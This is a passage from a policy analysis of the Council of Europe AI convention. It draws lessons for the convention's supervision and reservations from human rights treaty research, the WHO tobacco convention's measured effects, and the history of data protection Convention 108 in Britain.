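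Since 2006, the governments on the UN Human Rights Council have reviewed every country's human rights record through the Universal Periodic Review. Creamer and Simmons consider this a useful addition to expert review but not a replacement, because experts know the subject better and have more productive discussions with officials. A government may also hesitate to criticise an ally's police software if it uses the same product itself.

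The parties could fill many of the gaps through their rules of procedure. They could require each government to report every three years, say, and to publish its report in the languages its citizens use. They could invite shadow reports and publish those too. Two outside specialists could examine each report, question the government in a public hearing and draft conclusions for the conference to adopt. The government would then have to explain in its next report what it had done about each recommendation.

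The choice of representatives would also matter. A diplomat can repeat the official position but can rarely explain why a benefits office ignored its own risk assessment. If governments were asked to send officials who buy, test or supervise AI systems, some of those officials might take useful ideas back to their agencies. Creamer and Simmons make a similar recommendation for the UN reviews, and advise against grading countries because governments might concentrate on avoiding low marks.

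The AI convention could benefit from starting with few parties. The UN committees received an average of 129 reports a year by 2017, and sometimes took more than a year to respond to one. If the AI convention takes effect with five parties, they could review every party thoroughly without much work and establish habits that later members would have to accept. But the first members must agree on the rules by consensus, so a government that dislikes scrutiny can insist on weaker ones.

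Even if everyone agrees, rules of procedure cannot make the conference's recommendations binding or make governments report on activities they have exempted for national security. Specialists the conference appoints would also depend on governments for their positions. The UN committees have the same problem, and in 2000 almost half of their members were government employees.

If the conference published conclusions about individual countries, the Strasbourg court could cite them as it cites those of the UN committees. But its judges might give less weight to a compromise between governments than to the findings of independent specialists. That is another reason for the parties to publish the specialists' findings separately, even when the conference does not adopt them.

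### Who enters reservations, and to which duties

The AI convention also differs from most human rights treaties in how governments can limit their duties. It forbids almost all reservations but lets each party choose how to deal with private firms. No one can yet observe how that choice affects behaviour, so the closest evidence comes from reservations to older treaties.

In *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, Koremenos and Hong (2012) took a random sample of international agreements and found that those on human rights had vaguer wording and more reservations than those on economics, the environment or security. They asked whether this flexibility shows that the agreements are meaningless or that governments chose it for good reasons.

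If governments use reservations to get credit for joining a treaty while avoiding its duties, those that care least about rights should enter the most. If governments enter reservations because they expect to comply with the rest of the treaty, liberal democracies should enter more, since their courts and voters are more likely to hold them to it. Neumayer (2007) tested this in *Qualified Ratification* on six human rights treaties, counting declarations and similar statements as well as reservations. Liberal democracies entered more of these than other countries did.

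This result supports the second view, but it does not show that countries without reservations are more committed. A dictator who plans to ignore a whole treaty does not need to exclude one article. Syria or North Korea could join the AI convention without reservations, if the other parties let them in, and still not intend to change anything.

In *Reserving Rights*, Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020) recorded reservations to each paragraph of ten human rights treaties. They found that governments were more likely to enter a reservation when a paragraph created a strong, precise obligation that required action at home. The type of government and legal system did not fully explain the pattern. Governments appear to read treaties closely and exclude the most demanding parts. An expanded version of the dataset has 77,821 observations and only 1,013 reservations, so governments usually accept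 a duty as written.

*‘Reserved Ratification’* (McKibben and Western, 2018) found that leaders in different kinds of state use different types of reservation, depending on the problems that ratifying would cause them. For example, a leader has reason to limit what judges can enforce only if the judges are independent.

These findings suggest that the AI convention could forbid most reservations without burdening governments much because few of its duties are both strong and precise. A uniform duty to regulate private firms would probably have attracted the most reservations, but the negotiators let each party choose its own approach.

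### Why governments withdraw reservations

Some governments later withdraw their reservations. *Social Pressure in the International Human Rights Regime* (Boyes, Zvobgo and colleagues, 2024) studied these withdrawals across the nine main UN human rights treaties. Other parties to a treaty have a year to object to a reservation, and they objected 597 times up to 2014. Their most common complaint was that the reservation went against the treaty's basic purpose. The Netherlands, Sweden, Germany, Finland and Norway objected most often.

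An objection to a reservation usually has little legal effect, because the objecting government normally agrees that the rest of the treaty still applies between the two countries. Boyes and colleagues nevertheless found that pressure from other governments, and from the expert committees during reviews, led states to withdraw reservations. Pakistan, for instance, entered a reservation rejecting the Human Rights Committee's authority to review its reports. Many governments objected, Amnesty International and the International Commission of Jurists publicly called for a change in June 2011, and Pakistan withdrew the reservation later that year.

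This suggests that governments can influence one another without sanctions, which is encouraging for the AI convention. Several of the countries that object to reservations most often are likely to be members, though the Netherlands, Sweden, Germany and Finland will be represented through the EU. But withdrawing a reservation changes a state's legal duties, while its police or welfare offices may carry on as before. A government may also find it easiest to withdraw a reservation once its law already meets the standard, in which case the withdrawal comes after the improvement.

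There is less evidence on how reservations affect later conduct. Boyes and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that reservations limit leaders' legal exposure, keep domestic standards low and weaken judges who would apply the international rule, but they note that the practical impact is not entirely clear. The effect is hard to measure because a government enters a reservation where it already expects to fall short, so poor conduct afterwards may reflect the problem that led to the reservation.

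### Whether choice empties a treaty

Opting out of some of a treaty's duties can be a sign of good faith and still remove most of the treaty's effect. A government that carefully excludes three articles probably intends to keep the other thirty. But if the three it excluded would have required new laws or money, it may already have been complying with the rest, which would make its remaining promises what Downs and colleagues call shallow.

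Suppose a treaty has ten duties and a government already performs eight of them. If it enters reservations to the other two, it can comply without changing anything. If it accepts one of them and excludes the other, the treaty can still make a difference, and the government might not have joined without the reservation. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by counting reservations. They need to know which duties each government was already performing, as the Swiss lawyers tried to establish before their government signed the AI convention.

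The case for flexibility is therefore strongest when a government's choice is specific and other governments can challenge it. A government making a reservation has to identify what it will not accept, so critics know what to challenge and its other duties still apply. Ukraine declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" on private firms, without specifying what it accepts or rejects. The AI convention expressly allows that option, so another party would struggle to object on legal grounds.

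The conference could make these declarations more like reservations by asking each government to list the duties it will apply to private firms, the law or programme it will use for each, and the reasons for any gap. It could then return to the gaps at every review. This would make Norway's unconditional promise easy to check, and a government that had promised only unspecified measures would have to say publicly what they were.

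## The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (the tobacco convention) in 2003. Like the AI convention, it sets general duties, requires regular reports and has no sanctions. It is easier to study than a human rights treaty because many countries have yearly figures on cigarettes going back decades. Researchers can check whether governments passed the laws they promised and, separately, whether people smoked less. The evidence on laws is fairly encouraging, but the two main studies of smoking reached opposite conclusions.

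### How the duties became more detailed

The convention took effect on 27 February 2005 and had 183 parties by March 2026, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026). In WHO's summary of the main duties, parties must use taxes and prices to reduce demand, protect people from tobacco smoke, regulate packaging, ban advertising and help smokers quit. They must also act against smuggling and sales to minors.

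These duties leave a lot open, but it is much easier to see whether a country has banned cigarette advertising than whether its AI systems are adequately transparent. The tobacco convention is also worded more strictly. Its parties must "adopt and implement effective" measures, whereas parties to the AI convention may simply "maintain" the ones they have. Bettcher notes in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* that the treaty allows no "cherry-picking" among its duties. The AI convention, by contrast, lets each government decide how to deal with private firms.

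The tobacco convention's Conference of the Parties meets every two years and can adopt guidelines, amendments and protocols. Article 7 requires it to propose guidelines on several of the convention's main duties. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2026), it has adopted eight sets by consensus, which contain definitions and the main elements that national laws should include. The guidelines allowed governments to add detail without ratifying a new treaty each time.

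Binding additions took much longer. The conference adopted a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, and it took effect in 2018, fifteen years after WHO adopted the convention. At that pace, a police face recognition protocol to the AI convention would take effect in about 2039. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* presents the illicit trade protocol as a strength of the framework approach, but warns that treaty negotiations are expensive, can fail, and bring benefits only in the relatively distant future.

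The guidelines are probably the better model for the AI convention in its first decade. The convention's conference can already make similar recommendations, but it is not required to, so it could easily leave the general wording as it is.

### Ratification and tobacco laws

Hiilamo and Glantz (2021), in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures*, found that countries that had belonged to the convention for longer were more likely to have smoking bans and picture warnings on packets in 2018 and 2019. They accounted for each country's income, the capacity of its government and the policies it had before ratifying.

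Governments that were keen on tobacco control may have ratified first, so selection is a concern. But Hiilamo and Glantz found that a country's policies before ratification did not predict which measures it adopted later, except for taxes. This counts against the idea that early members were simply further ahead, though they may still have been more committed.

In another study, Gravely and colleagues tested whether the measures were associated with less smoking. *Impact assessment of the WHO FCTC over its first decade* says the study covered 107 parties and five measures: taxes, smoke-free places, health warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting. It compared the number of measures each country had put in place at the highest level between 2008 and 2014 with the change in its smoking rate between 2005 and 2015. A commentary excerpted by Movendi International calls the link between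 the measures and falling smoking statistically significant and large enough to matter, but says too few countries were meeting their obligations.

This is good evidence for the policies but only indirect evidence for the treaty. A country may ban smoking in restaurants because smoking is already becoming unpopular, so the ban and the decline in smoking can share a cause. Some of the decline after 2005 may also have come before the measures did.

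The parties commissioned an assessment of the convention's first decade. Its experts visited 12 countries and, according to *Impact of the WHO FCTC on tobacco control*, asked people there whether their country would have developed or passed a given measure without the treaty. This is the right question, and the parties to the AI convention could ask it too. The answers are not fully reliable, because people who have worked on a law for years are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise. The host governments had also volunteered, as the *Foreword by the Secretariat of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* acknowledges, and governments with little to show had less reason to volunteer.

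Even with these doubts, the convention probably sped up some tobacco laws. It also helped some governments defend them. When the tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's packaging rules before an international tribunal, Uruguay cited the convention in its defence and won.

### Hoffman's test of cigarette consumption

*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) examined cigarette consumption using national figures for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015. These countries accounted for more than 95 per cent of the world's consumption.

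Their first method was an interrupted time series. Researchers draw the trend before an event, extend it past the event, and check whether the later figures depart from it. Cigarette consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so a further fall after 2003 would prove nothing. Hoffman and colleagues instead tested whether consumption began to fall faster. They modelled the change in cigarettes per adult from one year to the next:

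yearly change = *a* + *b* × (years since the start) + *c* (after 2003 only) + *d* × (years since 2003)

The first two terms describe the old trend. Worldwide, *a* was about 22 and *b* was −1.67. Consumption was therefore rising by about 22 cigarettes per adult a year in the early 1970s, but this yearly change fell by 1.67 each year and turned negative in the mid-1980s. By 2003 consumption was falling by roughly 30 cigarettes per adult a year.

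The other two terms, *c* and *d*, measure any break in 2003, and would be negative if the convention had made consumption fall faster. *c* was +24, meaning that consumption fell more slowly than the old trend predicted, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −1 to 49, so this could be chance. *d* was close to zero. The results were much the same when Hoffman and colleagues moved the break to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year the treaty became binding on each country.

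This was a demanding test. If the old trend had continued, the yearly fall would have grown from about 30 cigarettes in 2003 to about 50 in 2015, so a convention that merely kept consumption falling at its 2003 pace would have looked like a failure. Without a treaty, the decline might well have slowed, because the people who quit first are often those who find it easiest.

The second method used relationships in the earlier data to predict each country's consumption after 2003 from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted. This gap is within the model's 95 per cent range, which extends to 364 cigarettes above the prediction, so the finding is compatible with the convention having had no effect, or even having usefully reduced smoking.

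### Rich and poor countries moved apart

The global average hid large differences between countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the second method predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Consumption was lower than predicted in Europe and higher in Asia. The first method also showed an improvement in Europe, but no significant change for high-income countries as a group.

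Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies moved their marketing and lobbying to countries with weaker rules. If so, the treaty could have reduced smoking in some places and increased it in others. A simpler explanation for the increase in Asia is that rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable. In Europe, countries joining the EU had to adopt strict tobacco rules anyway, which makes it hard to separate the treaty's effect from the EU's. The same problem applies to the AI convention's signatories in and around the EU.

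Europe also lost its lead. WHO set a target of cutting smoking by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2025, and *Placing smoking prevalence in the context of tobacco control measures in Europe* (2025) reports that only Africa and South-East Asia were on course to meet it. Europe's forecast reduction was 17 per cent.

### The replies and a more favourable estimate

Yach, Latif and Yurekli (2019), in *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users*, accepted Hoffman's overall conclusions but thought the study neglected the long-term value of treaties. Yach had helped develop the convention at WHO. In their account, the process began with a WHO resolution in 1970 and slowly persuaded governments to take diseases such as cancer more seriously. If so, Hoffman's data, which also start in 1970, include no period before the treaty's influence began. They added that some of the convention's measures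 fail in poorer countries. Large warnings on packets do little in India, for example, where shops sell cigarettes singly. All three worked for a foundation that received $80 million a year from Philip Morris International. The foundation's rules barred the company from influencing its work, but the funding is still relevant to their call for more attention to "harm reduction", a term that usually includes switching smokers to other nicotine products.

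Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) posed a stronger challenge in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*. They also used an interrupted time series, but looked at smokers under 25, who are more sensitive to price, and at how many people aged 45 to 59 had quit. They argued that cigarette use in the 1970s is a poor guide to trends decades later, and that 2003 was the wrong date because only five countries ratified that year. They compared the ten years before each country ratified with the ten years after, and allowed the trends to curve.

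| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Cigarettes per adult | Smoking among people under 25 |
| Countries in the global result | 71, including China | 170, excluding China |
| Source of the data | National figures on production, trade and sales | Surveys, with a model filling the gaps |
| Global result | No faster decline | Smoking rate 7.5 per cent below the earlier trend after ten years |
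| High-income countries | Over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted | Smoking rate 11.5 per cent above the earlier trend |
| Poorer countries | Over 500 more cigarettes a year than predicted | Smoking rate below the earlier trend, by 36.8 per cent in the poorest group |

Paraje and colleagues estimate that, ten years after ratification, there were 24 million fewer young smokers than there would otherwise have been (95 per cent confidence interval: 0.4 million to 47.6 million). They also find much larger declines in the 23 countries that had raised tobacco taxes substantially.

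Paraje and colleagues' criticism about dates is only partly fair, since Hoffman and colleagues had also tested each country's own ratification year. A bigger problem is that Paraje and colleagues' data include missing years estimated from the surrounding ones. Such estimates tend to smooth out the sudden changes that an interrupted time series needs to detect. Hoffman and colleagues had built their own dataset to avoid this. Paraje and colleagues acknowledged the risk and got similar results from 65 countries with better surveys, which reduces the concern but does not remove it.

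The studies disagree about which countries improved. Hoffman's study found progress in rich countries and setbacks in poor ones, and Paraje's found nearly the reverse. They measured different outcomes, so they could both be right, but neither gives much support to an explanation of how the treaty works. Neither study could compare members well with countries outside the convention, because only 13 UN member states had not joined by 2019. The treaty probably encouraged laws that reduce smoking, so a modest effect on smoking is plausible, but the data are not enough to establish how large it was, or even that there was one.

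### A review of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a later review by Hoffman, Poirier and other researchers (2022), examined whether treaties in general work. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman explains that the team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically.

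The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour. To compare them on one scale, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). A result far above zero is strong evidence that the treaty worked as intended, and one far below zero is strong evidence of harm.

Z-statistics make the results comparable, but they measure the strength of the evidence more than the size of the effect. Suppose one treaty reduces a harm by 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.25 points, and another reduces it by 20 per cent, with a standard error of 10. The first scores 4 and the second 2, though the second may have done far more good. Fields with large, precise datasets, such as trade, have an advantage on this scale.

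*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance had consistently positive results. It found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN children's rights convention had the worst results and was associated with more child labour. The best social outcomes included lower child labour among members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

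The team also examined four treaty features. Treaties outside trade and finance had better results if they included enforcement mechanisms, such as fines or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" if they lack enforcement. The AI convention is outside trade and finance and lacks enforcement mechanisms.

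### Whether enforcement made the difference

Governments choose whether to accept penalties in a treaty based on its subject and its other members. A treaty among a few like-minded states may have both strong enforcement and willing members, and the willingness, rather than the enforcement, could explain the results.

One reason to suspect this is the review's finding that treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to do better. That could mislead if, to use invented figures, 60 per cent of treaties among small groups succeeded, only 20 per cent of treaties open to the whole world did, and enforcement made no difference to either.

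| Invented example | With enforcement | Without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Small-group treaties (60 per cent succeed) | 8 | 2 |
| Worldwide treaties (20 per cent succeed) | 2 | 8 |
| Expected successes | 5.2 out of 10 | 2.8 out of 10 |

In this example, treaties with enforcement succeed almost twice as often, even though enforcement has no effect. Researchers can adjust for group size if they have recorded it, and the team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included a method for comparing several features at once. It is much harder to adjust for how much each government wanted the treaty to succeed. A simple comparison could also understate the effect of enforcement if governments reserve penalties for the duties they are most tempted to break, as the argument about deep treaties implies.

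In an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier said that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism, so formal sanctions are not always necessary. But trade partners can retaliate without a court, so even without an enforcement mechanism, states may face a good deal of pressure that the AI convention's parties cannot apply.

Even the success of trade treaties is less settled than the review suggests. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,547 earlier estimates of how the World Trade Organization and its predecessor affected trade, and finds that they vary widely in size and differ in direction.

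The finding on oversight and transparency may be compatible with the studies by Creamer and Simmons, in which repeated reviews were associated with better practice, although the two seem to conflict. Almost every UN human rights treaty requires reports, so there are few treaties without this requirement to compare. Coding a treaty as having oversight also does not account for how many reviews each government has gone through.

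The review's results on timing may be more useful for the AI convention. Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signing found the largest improvements, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than the law that follows. If so, the AI convention may already have had some of its effect, for instance when Switzerland began planning its rules during the talks. But governments may also sign treaties when they are already changing their policies, and the tobacco study found no break in consumption trends when negotiations began in 1999.

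The review is a good reason not to expect much from a weakly enforced treaty. It is weaker evidence that sanctions would make such a treaty effective, because governments unwilling to accept sanctions might not join.

### Regulating companies and restraining the state

The tobacco convention mainly requires governments to regulate companies and, through taxes and smoking bans, the public. A health minister who wants stricter rules can use the treaty against the industry, and a finance minister may welcome the tax revenue. Under the AI convention, governments mainly agree to limit their own use of AI, so compliance restricts parts of the state itself, such as a police force that wants face recognition or a welfare ministry that wants to use AI to find fraud.

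In the tobacco data, China comes closest to the case of a government that must restrict its own operations, because state-owned companies supply most of its cigarettes. Paraje and colleagues found that smoking among people under 25 there rose from 10.7 per cent in the year of ratification to 13.1 per cent ten years later, while the average for other countries fell. They point to the state's interest in keeping up sales. China is only one country, and its quickly rising incomes may also have contributed, but its experience is a reason for caution about treaties that require a government to act against its own operations.

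Governments also knew what would reduce smoking when they wrote the guidelines, and could check the results in yearly figures. No equivalent figure exists for the harm that public bodies do with AI. Tobacco is a closer parallel for the AI convention's rules on private firms. An AI company, like a tobacco company, may respond to strict rules in one country by shifting its sales effort to another, so the parties would need to look beyond their own borders to know whether the rules had reduced harm or moved it.

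## Earlier Council of Europe treaties on data protection and national minorities

The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, Convention 108, is the closest precedent for the AI convention. It governs how governments and firms process personal data on computers, allows exceptions for state security, and created no court. Britain passed its first data protection law largely so that it could ratify the treaty, mainly because British firms stood to lose business otherwise. Neither the AI convention nor the Council of Europe's treaty on national minorities carries a similar threat. The minorities treaty relies instead on independent experts who visit each country and publish their findings.

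### What Convention 108 asked of governments

The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981) sets out principles for handling personal data. Anyone who processes such data must obtain it fairly and lawfully, use it only in ways compatible with stated purposes, and keep it accurate. They may hold only as much data as those purposes require, and only for as long as they require it. People must be able to find out whether someone has a file on them, see what it contains, and have unlawfully processed data corrected or erased.

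These principles are about as general as those in the AI convention, but governments have less choice in how they carry them out. Each party must put them into domestic law by the day the treaty takes effect for it, whereas it can meet much of the AI convention through guidance or internal procedures. Convention 108 also has no blanket exemption for national security. A government may depart from the main principles to protect state security or fight crime, but only if its law provides for this and the measure is necessary in a democratic society, much like the test under Article 8 of the ECHR. A separate clause weakens this limit by letting governments declare that the convention will not apply to certain categories of files, as long as their own data protection law does not cover those files either.

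The treaty provides for minimal supervision and requires no national reports. It set up a committee of government representatives that must meet at least every two years. The committee can give an opinion on how the treaty applies, but only if a party asks for one. It has mostly written guidance. Its *Work Programme for the Period 2026-2029* (2025) lists recent guidelines on political campaigns, digital identity and voter registration, and planned guidelines on large language models.

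Spain's case shows that the treaty could do little about a party that ignored its deadline. Spain ratified in January 1984 without a data protection law and did not pass a general one until 1992, seven years after the treaty took effect. In Hansard (1984), the official record of Britain's Parliament, a minister explains that Spain considered parts of its constitution relevant, but that Britain could not ratify until it had a law in force.

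Convention 108 took effect in October 1985, after five ratifications, and by December 1990 ten of the 18 signatories had ratified it. Sweden, France, Norway and West Germany already had data protection laws when they joined, so their membership is weak evidence of the treaty's influence. Britain is a more informative case because it had no such law when it signed.

### Why Britain passed a law in 1984

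British governments had been considering data protection for more than a decade. In 1972, an official committee under Kenneth Younger proposed principles for handling personal data. In 1978, another committee, under Norman Lindop, recommended an independent authority to enforce such rules. *Data protection legislation in the United Kingdom* (Warren and Dearnley, 2005) describes how progress then slowed while ministers consulted again and objected to the bureaucracy. In December 1980, weeks before the convention opened for signature, the government told Parliament that it had not decided whether to sign (Hansard, *Data Protection*).

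The British government announced in March 1981 that it would legislate on data protection, and signed the Council of Europe's data protection convention, Convention 108, that May. A general election interrupted the first bill, and Parliament passed the second in 1984.

The Lord Chancellor told the House of Lords that the bill's purpose, apart from its own merits, was to let Britain ratify the convention. He warned that countries with data protection laws would otherwise restrict the data they sent to Britain (Hansard, 1983). In the Commons, the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, spoke of protecting Britain's trading position and giving other countries no excuse for sanctions (Hansard, 1983). His successor, Leon Brittan, called ratification "the central target of the legislation" and said it would admit Britain to a "European data protection club" (Hansard, *Data Protection Bill*).

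Ministers had a motive to stress trade, since they were asking businesses to accept a new duty to register, but their critics gave the same explanation. Lord Elwyn-Jones, speaking for the Labour opposition, said the convention had presented "a pistol to the Government's head" and described an unprecedented alliance of industry, trade unions, computing professionals, consumers and civil liberties campaigners. McBride (1984), in *Citizen's Privacy and Data Banks*, also attributes the change to pressure from the computer industry. This resembles how Simmons expects treaties to work inside a country, except that here the campaigners' most useful allies were companies with money at stake.

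### How the trade threat worked

Article 12 of Convention 108 bars a party from blocking transfers of personal data to another party solely to protect privacy, with limited exceptions. The guarantee does not extend to countries outside the treaty.

If a Swedish insurer had wanted to send customer records to a computer centre in London in 1983, Sweden could have stopped the transfer under its own law because Britain offered no comparable protection. Once both countries belonged to the convention, Sweden would normally have had to allow it. The convention lets each party decide whether to allow transfers to countries without comparable laws, so McBride goes too far in writing that the convention itself did not permit them.

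Britain wrote the same distinction into its *Data Protection Act 1984*, which created a Data Protection Registrar who could block transfers of data abroad. If the destination country was a party to the convention, the registrar generally had to show that the recipient would pass the data on to a country outside the convention, and that this would probably lead to a breach of the Act's principles.

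Several European countries had restricted data transfers before 1981, so Britain would have faced some pressure even without the treaty and might well have legislated eventually. The convention made the pressure easier to act on, because it set out how much protection would be enough and provided for free movement of data in return. It also influenced the law's contents. Brittan defended the public register of data users as a simple way to meet the treaty's requirement that people be able to discover files about themselves. The data protection principles followed the treaty too, though the Lord Chancellor traced them back to the Younger committee.

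Few of the older treaties offer such direct evidence of an effect on national law. Britain had put off legislation for years, then acted soon after the treaty appeared and gave ratification as a main reason for doing so. It waited until August 1987 to ratify, shortly before the whole Act became enforceable.

### A law that went little further than the treaty

McBride describes the Act as at most an attempt to meet the convention's minimum requirements. The Act left out paper files, which the convention made optional. The Lindop committee had wanted an authority that could inspect computer systems without warning, and codes of practice with the force of law. The government chose a single registrar with a small staff, partly to keep costs down.

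The Act's exemptions were widest where it might have restricted the state. A minister could sign a certificate that national security required an exemption for certain data, and the certificate counted as conclusive evidence. Probably no one in Britain could then have tested whether the exemption was necessary in a democratic society, as the convention required. Lord Elwyn-Jones also thought that the exemptions for tax and especially immigration control might breach the convention. Whitelaw replied that the government had claimed fewer exemptions than the convention allowed. No court or expert body had the power to decide whether the exemptions complied with it.

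The Act let the police refuse people access to their files only if access would harm purposes such as preventing crime. Yet a peer told the House of Lords that many people had found the police "almost invariably" claimed an exemption (Hansard, 1998). A speaker in another debate that month said that a number of closed-circuit television systems fell outside the Act (Hansard, 1998). The peer's account is second-hand and therefore weak evidence, but it suggests that the Act changed police practice less than its text implied.

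### The AI convention has no trade clause

The AI convention has no equivalent of Article 12. It neither gives firms from member countries a right to sell AI systems or services in other member countries nor places new restrictions on firms from countries that stay out. The strongest commercial pressure comes from the EU's AI Act, which applies to systems sold in the EU wherever their makers are based. A Canadian company selling there must obey the Act whether or not Canada ratifies the convention.

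The EU could later give countries an incentive to join the AI convention. Under its data protection law, the European Commission should consider whether a country has joined Convention 108 when deciding if personal data can move there freely. The AI Act gives members of the AI convention no similar advantage.

Even such a trade incentive might do little to change how governments themselves use AI, since a welfare office does not export its fraud-detection program. Commercial pressure affected British government departments in 1984 because Convention 108 covers both the public and private sectors, so Britain could not get the trade guarantee by regulating firms alone. A trade benefit under the AI convention would also have to depend on regulating both sectors, and someone would have to check that governments were applying the rules to themselves. Otherwise, countries could collect the benefit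 by passing a law and doing little else.

### The institutions that gave the rules force

Brittan told Parliament that the data protection principles were too general for courts to enforce directly. The registrar would turn them into specific orders. If someone ignored an order, the registrar could prosecute them or remove them from the register, which would make it a crime for them to go on holding personal data. The 1981 convention required each party only to designate an authority to cooperate with the others, and the Council of Europe added a duty to create independent regulators in a 2001 protocol. The AI convention included such a duty from the start, in Article 26, and the British experience suggests that this duty may matter more than the wording of the convention's principles.

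EU law added much stronger enforcement. In 1995 the EU adopted a data protection directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 1998. The European Commission could take a government that failed to do so to the EU's court. Britain's Parliament replaced the 1984 Act with a law that covered some paper records, as a minister explained in Hansard (1998). Britain had left these records out for 14 years, as the convention allowed, but the directive led it to include them within three years.

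Convention 108 still deserves some credit for the directive's contents. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Protocol amending the Convention* (2018) says that EU rules give substance to the convention's principles and extend them. The organisation has an interest in saying so, but the two sets of principles are plainly similar.

The Strasbourg court also used Convention 108 in its 2008 judgment on British police records of fingerprints and DNA. It cited the convention's rules against holding excessive data, or keeping data longer than necessary, to explain which safeguards Article 8 of the ECHR requires. Parliament passed new limits on keeping such records in 2012. The judgment was binding under the ECHR, but part of the standard it applied came from Convention 108. Stoyanova expects judges to use the AI convention in much the same way.

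The convention's own effect is therefore easiest to see before 1995. In Britain, it helped produce a law that gave people new rights over their data but left the state with broad exemptions. Other institutions later narrowed some of the gaps.

### Convention 108+ and the review of security exceptions

In 2018 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that would turn its data protection treaty, Convention 108, into Convention 108+. The new version removes governments' option to exclude whole categories of files from the treaty by declaration. Governments could not comply with it through voluntary codes of practice alone.

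The updated Article 11 still allows exceptions for national security and defence. Each exception must be set out in law, respect the essence of people's rights, and be necessary and proportionate. Data processing for these purposes must have "independent and effective review and supervision" under national law, though a government can give this task to a body other than its data protection authority.

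The AI convention lets a government exempt an intelligence service that uses face-matching software to track suspects. But under Convention 108+, the service would be processing personal data, so the government would need a legal basis for any exception and someone independent to review the program.

The new treaty committee will evaluate how well parties carry out their duties, but governments can exempt security and defence work from this evaluation and from several of their regulators' powers. Experts who examined Article 11 for the Council of Europe (2021) called some of its exceptions "remarkably broad" and recommended narrowing them. The existing committee adopted guidelines on the article in 2025. These may help governments interpret the article but cannot change its text.

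Convention 108+ was still not in force in late 2026. It needs 38 ratifications, and Moldova's in May was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). Once in force, it will bind only the parties that have ratified it. Britain signed in 2018 but has not ratified. The high threshold explains much of the delay, since the original convention needed only five ratifications.

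The AI convention also needs five ratifications and recently received its second. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified it on 28 October 2026 (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026), becoming the first Council of Europe member state to do so. At least two of the remaining three ratifications must come from other member states.

### Expert visits under the minorities convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities took effect in February 1998. It covers matters such as minority languages, schools and political participation, and its wording is at least as loose as the AI convention's. Where many members of a minority live, for example, governments must "endeavour to ensure, as far as possible" that those people can use their language with officials, if they ask to and there is a real need. The treaty does not define a national minority,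 which leaves governments much room to decide which groups to protect.

The supervision of the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities is much stronger than its wording. Each government reports within a year of joining and then every five years. An Advisory Committee of 18 independent experts studies the report and normally visits the country to meet officials and minority organisations. It then writes an opinion, which becomes public, and the government can respond. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopts the final recommendations. The treaty's text does not mention country visits, but the experts made them routine with governments' agreement.

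In 2014, after repeated criticism, Britain recognised the Cornish, from the far south-west of England, as a national minority under the convention. The Advisory Committee had urged it to reconsider their exclusion. The treaty mattered because it created the status that Cornish campaigners were asking for. Domestic politics probably helped too, since the Liberal Democrats were in the governing coalition and held half of Cornwall's seats in Parliament. The practical results were modest. In 2016 the government ended its funding for the Cornish language, and the 2021 census had no tick-box for Cornish identity.

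When Denmark ratified the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities in 1997, it declared that the convention would apply to the German minority in South Jutland. In its first opinion in 2000, the Advisory Committee objected that Denmark had excluded other groups, including the Roma, without properly considering their claims. Denmark replied that the Roma had no long historical connection with the country, and it has kept its declaration. Denmark is a rich democracy with independent courts, so expert criticism can fail even where conditions seem favourable.

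Neither case gives an average effect, and other pressures also affected both. But the cases suggest that published opinions help most when a group already has political allies who can use them.

| Supervision | Convention 108 (1981 text) | Minorities convention | AI convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| National reports | None required | Within a year, then every five years | Within two years, then no set interval |
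| Main reviewers | Government representatives | Independent experts, then governments | Governments |
| Country visits | None provided for | Normal practice | None provided for |
| Findings on each country | None required; the committee gives opinions if a party asks | Published opinion and recommendations | None required |

The Advisory Committee could keep raising the position of the Roma even though Denmark had declared them outside the treaty. The AI convention has no independent body of its own that could keep questioning a government's use of the national security exemption.

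## The Dutch welfare-fraud system that a court stopped

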